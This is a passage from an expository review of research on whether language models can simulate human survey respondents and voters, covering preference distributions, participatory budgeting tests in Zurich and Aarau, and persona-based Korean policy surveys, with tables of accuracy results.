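|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.207 |
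| Llama 3 70B | 0.396 | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.427 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.265 | 0.297 | 0.221 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.394 | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.219 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| Equal shares | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Naming the group greatly improved the estimates for the polls, which included many political questions. For the books, it made all five models' estimates worse, and less accurate than assuming equal shares. A person's party is useful for predicting their opinion about gun laws but is little use for predicting what they think of most novels.

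The personas also introduced stereotypes. When the prompt specified Democrats, the models put 25% of the answers at "very likely" to read the book and 13% at "very unlikely", compared with 12% and 33% among real Democrats. Adding the examples greatly reduced this error.

With examples, four of the five models did slightly better than equal shares on the books. There was little room to do better, because only about 18 people from each group rated each book. A sample that small would typically differ from the group's true distribution by about 0.15, so even a perfect estimate would have had roughly that much error. The best models had an error of about 0.21, so they achieved perhaps a fifth of the possible improvement over equal shares.

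Meister and colleagues also asked people to estimate the percentages for the US polls and the books. People's average error was 0.25, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. The researchers did not find the comparison encouraging, since nobody would replace a survey with other people's guesses about its results.

They suggest that researchers who need individual answers should ask the model for percentages, then use separate software to sample answers from them. This gives a suitable spread of answers to each question but, like a single Plackett-Luce model, omits correlations between tastes. If the same 30% of a group would read each of two war memoirs, sampling answers separately for each book would produce only about 9% who would read both.

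### When the stated percentages and the model's own answer disagree

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared stated percentages with log-probabilities on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked three open-weight models to answer as a typical respondent from each country, then asked the same models for the percentages. For 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the one the model was most likely to give.

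A model might, for example, estimate that 40% of a country would choose A and 35% would choose B, yet choose B whenever a researcher asked it to answer as someone from that country. Two researchers using the same model could then disagree about the country's most popular answer because one asked for percentages and the other asked for individual answers.

The stated percentages were closer to the human distributions than the log-probabilities were. They scored 0.84 to 0.88 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1 based on the Wasserstein distance between ordered answers, while the log-probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80. But when Liu and colleagues measured only how close the leading answer was to the leading human answer, the two methods were practically equal, with averages of 0.788 and 0.787, so the advantage of stated percentages came from how they were spread across the possible answers.

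The researchers measured spread with normalized entropy, which is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if every answer is equally common. Across six models and the three sets of surveys from the 2024 comparison, including the books, the average was 0.32 for log-probabilities, 0.85 for stated percentages and 0.75 for people. Compared with people's answers, the log-probabilities were much too concentrated and the stated percentages were somewhat too even.

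Percentages that are too even can still score well where opinion is evenly divided. When the prompt named no country, OLMo 3.1's stated percentages matched Mongolia better than all but one other country or region, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Opinion in Mongolia was close to evenly divided, so equal shares for every answer would have scored 0.863 there, while the model scored 0.888. For the United States, equal shares would have scored 0.800, and the model scored 0.892. The random sushi orderings benefited from their spread in a similar way.

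Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two distributions:

mixture = w × log-probability distribution + (1 − w) × stated distribution.

They choose the weight w so that the mixture's top answer usually matches the model's own most likely answer. This raised agreement from 72% to 96%, but it also moved the mixture's percentages further from the human ones, increasing the total variation distance from 0.29 to 0.34. The mixture's entropy was 0.73, almost the same as for people, so its answers were spread out about as much as theirs.

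The mixture is useful for describing how a model behaves. A researcher who wants to estimate what people prefer should use the stated percentages if they are closer to the human data, even if the mixture agrees better with the model's own answer.

### Why sampled answers concentrate

The question is partly the cause, because a language model that makes the best guess for each person produces a poor sample of the group. Suppose 60% of a group prefers tea and 40% prefers coffee. If the model has no other information, tea is the best guess for every member, and the model cannot balance its answers across separate calls. Always answering tea is right for 60% of people, while answering tea at random 60% of the time and coffee 40% of the time is right for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

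Meister and colleagues note that this concentration is especially strong in models trained with human feedback. Such training rewards the reply that raters prefer, so a model can get the most reward by giving that reply every time, and it gets no extra reward for matching the share of people who hold each view. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) refers to related research on mode collapse, in which a model's replies become less diverse during fine-tuning.

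A setting called temperature, T, also affects the answers. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so values of T below 1 make common answers even more common. At T = 0.2, probabilities of 60% and 40% become 88% and 12%.

Raising the temperature does not always add much variety to the answers. Huang and colleagues asked a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to name one destination for a traveler from Indianapolis. At a temperature of 0.2, all 300 calls returned Chicago's O'Hare airport. At 1.0, 97% returned O'Hare and the other 3% returned Chicago's second airport, Midway. When they asked instead for a list of destinations with probabilities, a single call returned about 35 airports.

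The problem also occurred with the biased coin, even though the prompt gave the correct probability, so missing knowledge about people can't be the only cause. Adding personas can make answers vary more between demographic groups, but answers may still cluster within each group, as they did in the South Korean survey described later.

### Nine models and 300 airports

Stated percentages also depend on which language model produces them. Huang and colleagues tested nine open-weight models, three each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They gave the models a traveler's age, education and departure airport, along with a list of 300 US airports, and asked for the probability of traveling to each airport in the next 12 months. These percentages differ slightly from the stated distributions above because they describe one traveler's plans rather than the shares of a group.

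Only 40% of the models' lists had probabilities that summed to between 0.95 and 1.05, so the researchers rescaled every list to sum to 1.

They compared lists using the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q, it first takes their average, m = (p + q)/2, and then measures how far each of the two is from m:

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/mᵢ).

The sums run over all the airports, and an airport with probability 0 adds nothing to its sum. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical, and ln 2 (0.693) if they have no airport in common. With only two airports, shares of 75% and 25% compared with 25% and 75% give 0.13. Shares of 90% and 10% compared with 10% and 90% give 0.37, and 95% and 5% compared with 5% and 95% give 0.49.

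The table shows the main comparisons for the Llama models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The comparisons that change the prompt all use the 70-billion-parameter model.

| Comparison | Jensen-Shannon divergence |
|---|---|
| Same prompt repeated, 405 billion | 0.15 |
| Same prompt repeated, 70 billion | 0.17 |
| Same prompt repeated, 8 billion | 0.48 |
| Summer or winter | 0.10 |
| With or without age and education | 0.13 |
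| Different education | 0.26 |
| Regional or major departure airport | 0.31 |
| Different age | 0.33 |
| 70 billion or 405 billion | 0.36 |
| 70 billion or 8 billion | 0.47 |
| 405 billion or 8 billion | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt. The two larger models produced the same most likely destination for only 6 of the 20 combinations of age and education, though they belong to the same family.

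The evidence does not firmly support the ranking in the table. The difference is 0.36 between the two larger models and 0.33 for different ages, with uncertainties of 0.04 and 0.05, so the gap between these figures could be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge. The two largest figures both involve the 8-billion-parameter model, whose answers differ by 0.48 when the same prompt is repeated. Much of its apparent disagreement with the other models may therefore come from its own inconsistency.

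The gap between the two larger models is more convincing because it is about twice as large as the variation within either model. The data for the Qwen and Mistral families cover only one departure airport, and the differences between sizes were 0.14 to 0.28. The Llama range on the same basis was 0.17 to 0.33.

Averaging repeated lists made the results more stable. In the 70-billion-parameter model's lists for four departure airports, new destinations had mostly stopped appearing by the sixth call, and the most likely destinations settled before the rare ones. Changing the order of the 300 airports in the prompt had little effect, and O'Hare was among the top five in all 15 orders. The 8-billion model took 17 calls to settle and listed 100 destinations from Indianapolis, compared with 32 for the 70-billion model and 54 for the largest model. The most likely choices also settled first in tests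 with 300 restaurants and 300 household products.

A model that chose O'Hare for every traveler in every call would be perfectly stable, however inaccurate, and Huang and colleagues did not compare any of the lists with human choices. But the disagreement between models sets a minimum on the error of at least one of them. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like an ordinary distance, so the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances from a third. If the divergence between two models is 0.36, their distance is 0.6, and at least one of them must be 0.3 or more from the true distribution, a divergence of at least 0.09.

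This calculation cannot show which model is wrong. Models could also agree and still be wrong, because they could have learned the same mistakes from similar text. One way to check their answers would be to compare them with airline ticket records, which show where people flying from Indianapolis go.

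## A city budget in Zurich: simulated voters rank public projects

In participatory budgeting, a city sets aside money and lets residents vote on which local projects to fund. Turnout is usually low, and some researchers have proposed AI systems that would vote on a person's behalf. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of how closely such votes would match people's own. The test used two 2023 models, GPT-4 Turbo and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, an open-weight model from Meta.

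The human votes came from an earlier experiment by Yang, Hausladen and colleagues (2023), *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens*. In March 2023, 180 students at Zurich's two main universities voted on how to spend a fictional CHF 60,000 on 24 projects, most of them adapted from real proposals to the city. Each of four districts had two projects in each of three categories (nature, culture and transport), one costing CHF 5,000 and the other CHF 10,000. Funding all 24 would have cost three times the budget.

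The comparison covers four kinds of ballot:

- approve any number of projects
- approve exactly five
- distribute ten points
- choose five projects and rank them

Each language model cast 180 votes on each kind of ballot. The prompt gave the model the role of a university student in Zurich, listed the projects with their district, category and cost, and repeated the voting instructions the students had received.

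### Borda points

The researchers combined the ranked ballots using Borda points, with five points for a first place, four for a second, and so on down to one for a fifth. One of GPT-4's ballots ranked car-free Sunday festivals first, followed by a children's cooking workshop, speed bumps, a car-free Langstrasse and an open space at a public bathing area. The other 19 projects received no points from that ballot. The collective order ranks projects by their total points across all 180 ballots. A project that two voters rank second gets 8 points, more than the 6 points for a project that one voter ranks first and the other fifth.

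If voters ranked all 24 projects, Borda points would run from 23 for first place down to 0 for last. Fifth place would earn 19, four fewer than first place but ten more than the average project ranked below it. When voters rank only five projects, fifth place is still four points behind first but only one point ahead of an unlisted project. Ranking only five therefore gives more weight to the order within the top five and less to which projects are in the top five.

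The students' collective ranking depended little on the ballot format. Rankings from different formats had an average Kendall's tau of 0.81 for the students, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2. GPT-4's individual ballots varied much more across formats than its collective ranking did. The simulated voter in the example above chose only one project, the car-free Langstrasse, on both its ranked ballot and the ballot where it approved five projects.

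### Agreement with the students

For the main comparison, Yang and colleagues used the ballot with exactly five approvals. They used Kendall's tau to compare the collective orders and Jaccard similarity to compare individual ballots. Jaccard similarity is the number of projects on both ballots divided by the number on at least one of them. If a student and a simulated voter share two of their five projects, their ballots cover eight different projects, and the similarity is 2/8 = 0.25.

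The personas in the table came from a survey of the same students. Each persona stated a student's district and preferred categories, and how much district, category and cost mattered to them. The last row gives the expected results for ballots filled in at random.

| Voters | Collective order (tau) | Individual ballots (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | −0.04 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA-2 with personas | 0.12 | 0.21 |
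| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 with personas | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Random ballots | 0 | 0.13 |

Personas improved GPT-4's average order considerably, raising tau from 0.39 to 0.54. Of the 276 possible pairs of projects, the number in reversed order fell from about 84 to about 63. LLaMA-2's result is too weak to count as agreement, because two unrelated orders of 24 projects have a tau between −0.29 and 0.29 about 95% of the time.

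At the individual level, a similarity of 0.30 means that GPT-4 and the matching student chose a little over two of the same five projects, while random ballots share about one. Some of the improvement may come from personas that steered GPT-4 towards generally popular projects. Also comparing each simulated ballot with a random student's, as Baek and colleagues did for sushi, would show how much of the improvement this explains.

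Without personas, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport, especially cycling. It gave free bicycle repair workshops more than five times the share of votes that the students did, and gave practically no votes to five projects, including a plant festival and a children's festival. Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 relied on a stereotype of university students. LLaMA-2 had a different bias, giving the children's festival almost 11 times the students' share.

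LLaMA-2 also preferred cheap projects, while the students leaned towards expensive ones. The prompt template left out the students' bonus of up to CHF 20, which depended on how much of the budget went to the projects they had chosen. This bonus gave them an incentive to vote for expensive projects, although the report on the original experiment found no systematic preference for them.

### Personas that voted too literally

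The students gave nearly half of their votes to projects that matched their stated district and category interests. GPT-4 with personas gave a larger share of its votes to such projects. Yang and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that people also consider what benefits the community.

The wording of the personas may have contributed. In the survey, the students divided 100 points among the three categories. The personas described a category with more than 50 points as a "strong preference" and one with 33 to 50 as a preference, and left out any category with fewer than 33. One student gave 60 points to transport, 30 to nature and 10 to culture. The resulting persona mentions a strong preference for transport but doesn't mention nature, so it gives a model no basis for choosing the nature projects this student might have liked. Including the original points in the prompt would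 show how much of the error comes from the model.

On the open approval ballot, simulated voters with personas approved fewer projects than the students did, and the number they approved varied less. The students approved anywhere from two projects to all 24.

### Reversing the list and its labels

To test whether the ballot's layout mattered, the researchers reversed the list of projects and, in a separate test, reversed only the identification numbers. Reversing the list drastically changed LLaMA-2's collective order (a tau of −0.2). GPT-4 was less affected by the reversed list, but reversing the numbers moved some of its lowest-ranked projects towards the top. The explanations on individual ballots remained convincing, so the problem was visible only in the totals.

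The simulated voters did not generally favor projects near the top of the list, and a project's number did not significantly predict its rank in any version. A researcher therefore cannot correct for the effect of layout by subtracting a fixed bonus for early positions. Shuffling the projects and their numbers for every simulated voter would stop any one layout from shifting the total, though it would add noise to each ballot.

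The order in which the projects were listed may also have influenced the students' ranking. All 180 students saw the same order, so the size of this effect cannot be measured from their votes.

### Reasoning first, and a higher temperature

Yang and colleagues also asked the models to explain how their interests might affect their choices. The models did this before seeing the projects, so that they could not choose first and justify the choice afterwards. Explaining first made no significant difference for either model. GPT-4's overlap with individual students stayed the same, and LLaMA-2's fell from 0.21 to 0.19.

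The experiment tested only a narrow kind of reasoning. In the published example, GPT-4 mostly restates the persona at greater length, which adds no information about the student. If the model reasoned after reading the list, it could at least compare the projects.

Raising the temperature had a clearer effect. The researchers measured variety by the Jaccard distance between ballots, which is 1 minus the similarity. For GPT-4 without personas, the results were:

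| Temperature | Distance between two ballots | Agreement with the students' order (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.37 |

At a temperature of 1.0, two GPT-4 ballots typically shared between three and four of their five projects, and at 1.5 they shared about two and a half. The average ranking barely worsened because a higher temperature flattens the model's probabilities without changing which choices are most likely, and much of the added noise averages out over 180 ballots.

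The extra variety makes the amount of disagreement more realistic, but random variation around a preference for bicycles does not produce a group of voters who prefer nature projects. Giving the model personas can produce such a group if the mix of personas matches the population.

### A later test in Aarau

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) tested six language models on votes with two, five and 33 options. The models were GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3 8B, and the researchers collected the answers in 2023 and 2025.

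The two-option votes were the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, with personas from the survey Argyle and colleagues had used. The other votes came from Aarau, a Swiss city that let residents allocate CHF 50,000 in 2023. In a survey before the vote, residents chose among five hypothetical projects. In the real vote, they distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects. The Aarau personas included each person's background, political interests, views on how to choose winners and the types of project they supported. Removing the project types reduced the individual match the most.

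The researchers broke each ballot down into pairs of projects. Someone who approves project A but not project B prefers A to B, and the score counts how many of these preferences the simulated ballot repeats. The last column gives a calculated score for random ballots, assuming that the score is the share of the person's preferences repeated and that a random ballot approves two of the five projects or five of the 33.

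| Vote | Options | People | Individual match | Random ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US elections | 2 | about 17,000 | 84.5% | 50% |
| Aarau survey | 5 | 3,314 | 28.0% | 30% |
| Aarau vote | 33 | 505 | 5.7% | 13% |

Majumdar and colleagues conclude that language models represent individuals poorly on complex ballots, but the fall from 84.5% to 5.7% exaggerates how much worse the models became, because a longer list lowers the score even for random ballots. The Aarau scores are no better than chance on this calculation. The researchers may have used a stricter formula than they describe, but they give no random baseline, so the scores are not evidence that the models could predict individual preferences. The election result is easier to interpret, but the personas included the person's party, as in Argyle and colleagues' study.

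A neural network trained on the same personal traits scored only 1.7% higher than the language models on individual choices. The traits may therefore limit how well any method can predict those choices.

### Changing the kind of ballot

The researchers also checked whether simulated voters expressed the same preferences on different kinds of ballot. The match between ballots was 71 to 76% for four of the language models and 97% for people. Part of this gap is artificial, because people in the real vote filled in only the ballot with ten points. The researchers derived the other ballots from it, counting the project with the most points as the single choice and every project with any points as an approval, so a person's ballots could hardly be inconsistent with one another.

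Llama 3 had the highest consistency of the six models, at 76%, because it kept choosing from a small set of projects. A model can therefore score higher on consistency by choosing from fewer projects.

### When individual errors cancel out

A simulated election can produce the right collective result even if many individual votes are predicted incorrectly. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer project A and 40 prefer project B. If a language model mispredicts 30% of each group, A loses 18 votes, gains 12, and still wins with 54. If a second model mispredicts 30% of A's supporters but none of B's, A loses 18 votes and finishes with 42. The second model picks the wrong winner even though it predicts 82 votes correctly, compared with 70 for the first.

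GPT-4's tendency to favor bicycle projects in Zurich is a systematic error. It affected many ballots in the same direction, so collecting more ballots would not have removed it.

The simulated totals gave the right winner among the survey's respondents in all three US elections, but not always the right margin. In 2020 the leading candidate was 16 points ahead among the respondents but 5 points ahead among GPT-4o mini's simulated voters, an 11-point error that would have changed the winner of a close election.

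### Whether fair voting rules are resilient

The result also depends on the voting rule. Most cities use the greedy rule, which funds the project with the most votes, then the next, skipping any that no longer fit the budget. Aarau used the method of equal shares, which divides the budget equally among the voters and funds a project only if its supporters can pay for it from their shares. With 1,703 voters, each voter's share of the CHF 50,000 budget started at about CHF 29. A project costing CHF 2,300 therefore needed at least 79 supporters and one costing CHF 25,000 needed 852, though the method raises the shares if money is left over. A related method, Phragmén's rule, pays voters gradually and funds a project as soon as its supporters can afford it.

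Majumdar and colleagues' main claim is that these two proportional rules, which they call fair, are resilient to language models' errors. When simulated voters replaced everyone in Aarau, the winning projects under the proportional rules matched those chosen by human voters by 69.9% on average, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule.

Equal shares has this advantage partly because it chooses more projects. According to *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024), it chose 17 projects in Aarau, where the greedy rule would have chosen seven. Two sets of 17 projects drawn at random from 33 share 52% of their projects on average, compared with 21% for two sets of seven. When the researchers counted only as many equal-shares winners as the greedy rule had, the advantage shrank to 22.8%.

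Much of the remaining advantage may have little to do with AI. Cheap projects need few supporters under equal shares, so they tend to win regardless of who votes. When 80% of the human voters were removed at random and not replaced with simulated ones, about 83% of the original winners still won under equal shares. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge this built-in stability. A high collective match under equal shares is therefore weak evidence that the simulated ballots are good.

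Other studies disagree on whether equal shares is more stable than the greedy rule. In *Participatory Budgeting Designs for the Real World*, Fairstein and colleagues (2023) found that greedy results were highly sensitive to turnout and ballot type, while equal shares gave stable results even when most people did not vote. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes*, Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023) found equal shares less stable when they added random errors to the ballots of 460 real budget votes. Redrawing a quarter or less of the approvals made the outcome more likely than not to change in 187 of these votes under equal shares, compared with 77 under the greedy rule.

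The two findings are compatible because Boehmer and colleagues counted any change in the list of winners, however small. Under equal shares, one extra approval can change how much money several voters have left and so affect which later projects are funded. But on average, more than 95% of the funded projects kept their funding under every rule tested. A city that wants most of its winners to be right can be fairly confident with either rule, though funding for a borderline project is less certain under equal shares.

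Random errors tend to cancel out, so they are easier to withstand than errors the simulated voters share. To test resilience to a language model's own errors, researchers could give the simulated voters a shared bias, such as extra votes for every bicycle project, and measure how large it must be to change the winners under each voting rule.

### Voting for people who stay at home

Majumdar and colleagues also simulated only the people who seemed likely to abstain, meaning those with little interest in politics, weak digital skills or low trust in institutions. They measured how much of the loss caused by abstention the simulated votes recovered. For example, if abstention reduces the match with the full result from 100% to 80% and simulated votes raise it to 90%, the simulated votes have recovered half the loss.

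Recovery was up to 50% higher for people with low engagement than for a random group of the same size. Across all three groups, it was 7.5% higher under the proportional rules than under the greedy rule. These percentages depend on very few projects. According to the published counts, simulated voters corrected three projects for the group with weak digital skills, two for the group with low engagement and three for the group with low trust. These counts were the same under equal shares and the greedy rule.

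The researchers could check the simulated ballots because all 252 people in this test had voted. Nonvoters may have different preferences from voters who resemble them, so the results do not show that simulated votes would represent nonvoters accurately.

### Predicting the totals instead

A city that needs only the average ranking can skip the simulated voters and ask a language model to estimate the vote totals. Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Algorithmic Shortlisting in Participatory Budgeting*, using GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large 3 on six real budget votes in Toulouse, Wrocław and Warsaw. When they asked for a shortlist of the most popular projects, the results were close to random. They then asked for an estimate of each project's votes, one project at a time, and sorted the projects by the estimates.

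| Information about the previous vote in the same city | Tau, GPT-4o mini | Tau, Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23 to 0.36 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| All projects and their votes | 0.22 to 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Only the most similar projects and their votes | 0.34 to 0.53 | 0.39 to 0.56 |

When the prompt included past votes, the best results were about as good as the 0.54 that GPT-4 achieved with personas in Zurich, without a survey of voters' interests. The comparison is rough because the projects and voters differed. Conventional statistical models trained on the previous vote achieved 0.30 to 0.44 at best, depending on the city and year.

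The greedy rule needs only vote totals. The method of equal shares also requires knowing which projects each voter supports, so a city that uses it would still need individual ballots.

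## Policy priorities in South Korea: first and second choices by demographic group

Governments usually break down published surveys of policy priorities by sex, age, education and region to show who favors each policy. A synthetic panel that replaces such a survey should therefore reproduce both the differences between groups and the disagreement within each group. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested both with simulated South Koreans.

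The personas came from a set of seven million fictional Koreans that the chip maker Nvidia published in April 2026. Nvidia based them on official statistics, according to Digital Today (2026). Each has an age, sex, region, education, occupation and household, plus a written narrative. Jang and colleagues used 640 of them, four for every combination of two sexes, four age bands, four levels of education and five regions. No persona represents a particular respondent, so the study can test averages, spread and group differences, but not whether individual answers match.

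### Two versions of eight questions

Four of the questions came from a 2025 survey of 3,008 people by the Korea Environment Institute. The other four, about the low birth rate, came from a presidential committee's survey of 2,800 adults aged 20 to 49. Most questions listed five to nine policies and asked for a first and second choice.

The main test reduced each question to two contrasting policies, and the persona had to choose one. For climate strategy, the options were adapting to floods and heat waves or expanding renewable energy. The two statements had no labels and appeared in random order to avoid known biases.

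To get comparable human figures for the birth-rate questions, Jang and colleagues took the first- and second-choice results for the two policies and rescaled them to add up to 100%. If one policy had 30% and the other 20%, the human shares would be 60% and 40%. This leaves out people who preferred other policies on the list, while every persona had to pick one of the two. They therefore also gave the personas the original questionnaire, with all its options, and scored the first and second choices the same way as in the surveys.

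The table gives the percentage favoring the first policy in each pair. The synthetic answers are from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study.

| Question | People | No persona | Demographics only | Full persona | Full persona, original questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection or economic growth | 68 | 100 | 95 | 90 | 95 |
| Stronger penalties or voluntary efforts | 54 | 18 | 38 | 43 | 71 |
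| Climate adaptation or renewable energy | 70 | 1 | 89 | 97 | 50 |
| Solar and wind or recycling technology | 51 | 100 | 76 | 12 | 94 |
| Flexible work or higher parental-leave pay | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Childcare support or a better curriculum | 58 | 100 | 90 | 79 | 91 |
| Tax benefits or cash support | 56 | 0 | 15 | 11 | 9 |
| Easier housing loans or priority for new homes | 53 | 49 | 97 | 98 | – |
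| Average error, in points | – | 41 | 30 | 31 | 31 |

The other five models had average errors of 23 to 31 points. Assuming an even split on every question would have given an error of only 9 points, because South Koreans were closely divided on most questions.

The models did not do much better on the average order. With two policies, this order depends only on which one the majority prefers. GPT-6-sol matched the survey majority on five of the eight questions, and the other models matched it on four to six. All six models preferred cash support to tax benefits and voluntary efforts to penalties, while survey respondents slightly preferred the opposite in both cases.

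With the original questionnaire, the average error stayed at 31 points, but the answers changed substantially. Support for solar and wind over recycling technology rose from 12% to 94%. In a Plackett-Luce model, the other options on the list would not affect this share, so such a large change suggests that the answers do not fit the model, although the wording and scoring also changed. On housing, only 17 of the 640 personas put either of the two policies in their top two, too few for a usable share. Almost all the personas (99%) chose a third policy, dedicated housing supply, which only 34% of people had in their top two.

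### What the personas added

Telling GPT-6-sol only that it was a Korean citizen reduced the average error from 41 to 39 points. Adding sex, age, education and region reduced it to 30, and the full narrative did not reduce it further.

More than half of the net gain from demographics came from the climate strategy question, where the error fell from 69 points to 19. On housing, the error rose from 4 points to 44. A different set of eight questions could easily have given another result.

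Even a real improvement in a language model's average estimates does not show that the model knows how opinions vary with demographics. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) gave open-weight models the demographic profiles of real respondents to two US surveys. When the models had no other information about each person, the profiles brought their estimates for the whole population 8 to 10 points closer to the real answers. Profiles swapped at random between respondents helped just as much. Any description of a person seems to move the answers away from the model's default, even if it describes the wrong person.

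At the individual level, a third study found no clear benefit from personas. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) asked two small open-weight models 31 questions from the World Values Survey, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that included up to eight traits of a real US respondent. The table shows how often the models' answers matched that respondent's.

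| Prompt | Llama-2-13B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 37.0% | 39.1% |
| With persona | 36.6% | 39.8% |
| Random answers | 27.3% | 27.3% |

Neither difference between the plain and persona prompts was statistically significant. Personas changed the results on only a few questions, and the largest changes tended to occur in groups with few respondents. A plain prompt contains nothing about the person, so it can only have beaten random answers by choosing popular ones. Taday Morocho and colleagues did not report how well always guessing the most common human answer would have done. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result may not apply to current models.

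### Variation within groups

Jang and colleagues measured disagreement within a group by calculating how often two respondents of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of policies as their first and second choices.

| Question | Possible pairs | People | GPT-6-sol | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving environmental problems | 36 | 3.7% | 46.3% | 50.8% |
| Climate strategy | 28 | 5.3% | 46.7% | 92.9% |
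| Climate technology | 28 | 7.6% | 46.9% | 60.5% |

Two people choosing at random would pick the same pair of priorities 2.8% of the time with 36 possible pairs and 3.6% of the time with 28. Real people with the same demographic traits were therefore almost as varied as random choosers. If a group splits evenly among k pairs, two members agree with probability 1/k. GPT-6-sol's agreement rates correspond to a group split evenly between about two pairs, and the human rates to a group split evenly among 13 to 27 pairs.

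Some of this concentration could come from the temperature setting. At temperature 0, a language model usually repeats its answer to the same prompt, so most of the variety must come from differences between the personas. When the researchers asked the two-option questions again at temperature 0, GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers, and the rates for the six models ranged from 5% to 30%. Jang and colleagues also repeated the two-option test at temperature 1, but they report no matching pairs for that setting.

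Evidence from Europe suggests that more randomness would restore only a little of the missing variety. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 personas from European Social Survey respondents, using each person's country, circumstances and 21 personal values. They then measured how well a statistical model could predict the answers to 15 attitude questions from those traits. The figures below are scaled so that the total variation in people's answers equals 1.

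| Source of the answers | Variation the persona predicts | Remaining variation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.47 | 0.15 |

Gemini's total variation was 0.87, fairly close to the human level, but its answers varied too much between people with different profiles and too little among people with the same profile. A check of the overall spread could miss this. Suchecki and Florès also put each question to GPT-5-mini three times for 1,000 of the personas, and the variation between runs was only 12% of the variation among people that the traits leave unexplained.

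Correcting the percentages for each question helps more but still leaves unrealistic combinations of answers. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) compared complete sets of answers to 100 questions from people and synthetic respondents with the same demographic traits. They measured the distance from each real person to the most similar synthetic respondent and found the distance that 95% of people fell within. They then divided it by the same figure for the distances between each person and the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means the synthetic respondents cover the population as well as the real sample covers itself.

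On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. Drawing each answer independently from the correct percentages scored 1.16, even though this method ignores all links between answers. Correcting the language models' percentages for each question improved their scores to between 1.13 and 1.15. A statistical model that also included the links between pairs of questions scored 1.04, but it had the advantage of being fitted to the same people it was compared with.

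Llama 3.3 70B's synthetic respondents resembled typical people and did not cover less typical ones. On a US election survey, GPT-5.4-nano also produced combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

### The direction of group differences

In the Korean environment survey, 80% of women and 57% of men put environmental protection before growth. The personas match the direction of this difference if more female than male personas choose protection, by any margin. Across 110 such comparisons between groups, GPT-6-sol matched the direction in 49, reversed it in 51 and produced a tie in 10. The other models each matched the direction in between 29 and 51 comparisons.

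The results were mixed. On the question about protection and growth, GPT-6-sol correctly predicted that women favor protection more than men and that support rises with age. But support for protection fell with education, from 87% among people with at most a middle-school education to 68% among those with graduate degrees, while among the personas it rose from 86% to 98%.

The count of 49 out of 110 slightly understates how well the models did, because many of the human differences are small enough to be sampling noise. About a third of the comparisons are between regions, which mostly differed by only a few points. But in the 39 comparisons where people differed by more than five points, GPT-6-sol matched the direction of the difference in 14 and reversed it in 19.

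The direction of a group difference is also harder to get right when nearly all personas choose the same option. When 99% of male personas and 100% of female personas choose flexible work, a few answers determine which group is ahead. But even on the question about penalties and voluntary efforts, where the personas were most divided, GPT-6-sol matched only 10 of 22 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter test that separates missing differences from reversed ones. A difference counted only if it was at least five points and clearly larger than sampling noise. In a US survey about economic inequality, the median model reproduced 42% of 1,281 human differences when prompted with each person's profile and eight earlier answers. Most of the rest were missing or too small, and about one in nine of the differences the models produced pointed the wrong way. By this standard, many of the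 Korean reversals would count as missing differences.

The median model reproduced 76% of the differences in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The Korean questions were all about attitudes. In one US example, Roman Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government is not responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models predicted that atheists would be more likely to say so.

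The profiles contained enough information to predict most of the attitude differences. A conventional statistical model given the same information, and trained on other people's answers to the same questions, reproduced 77% of them.

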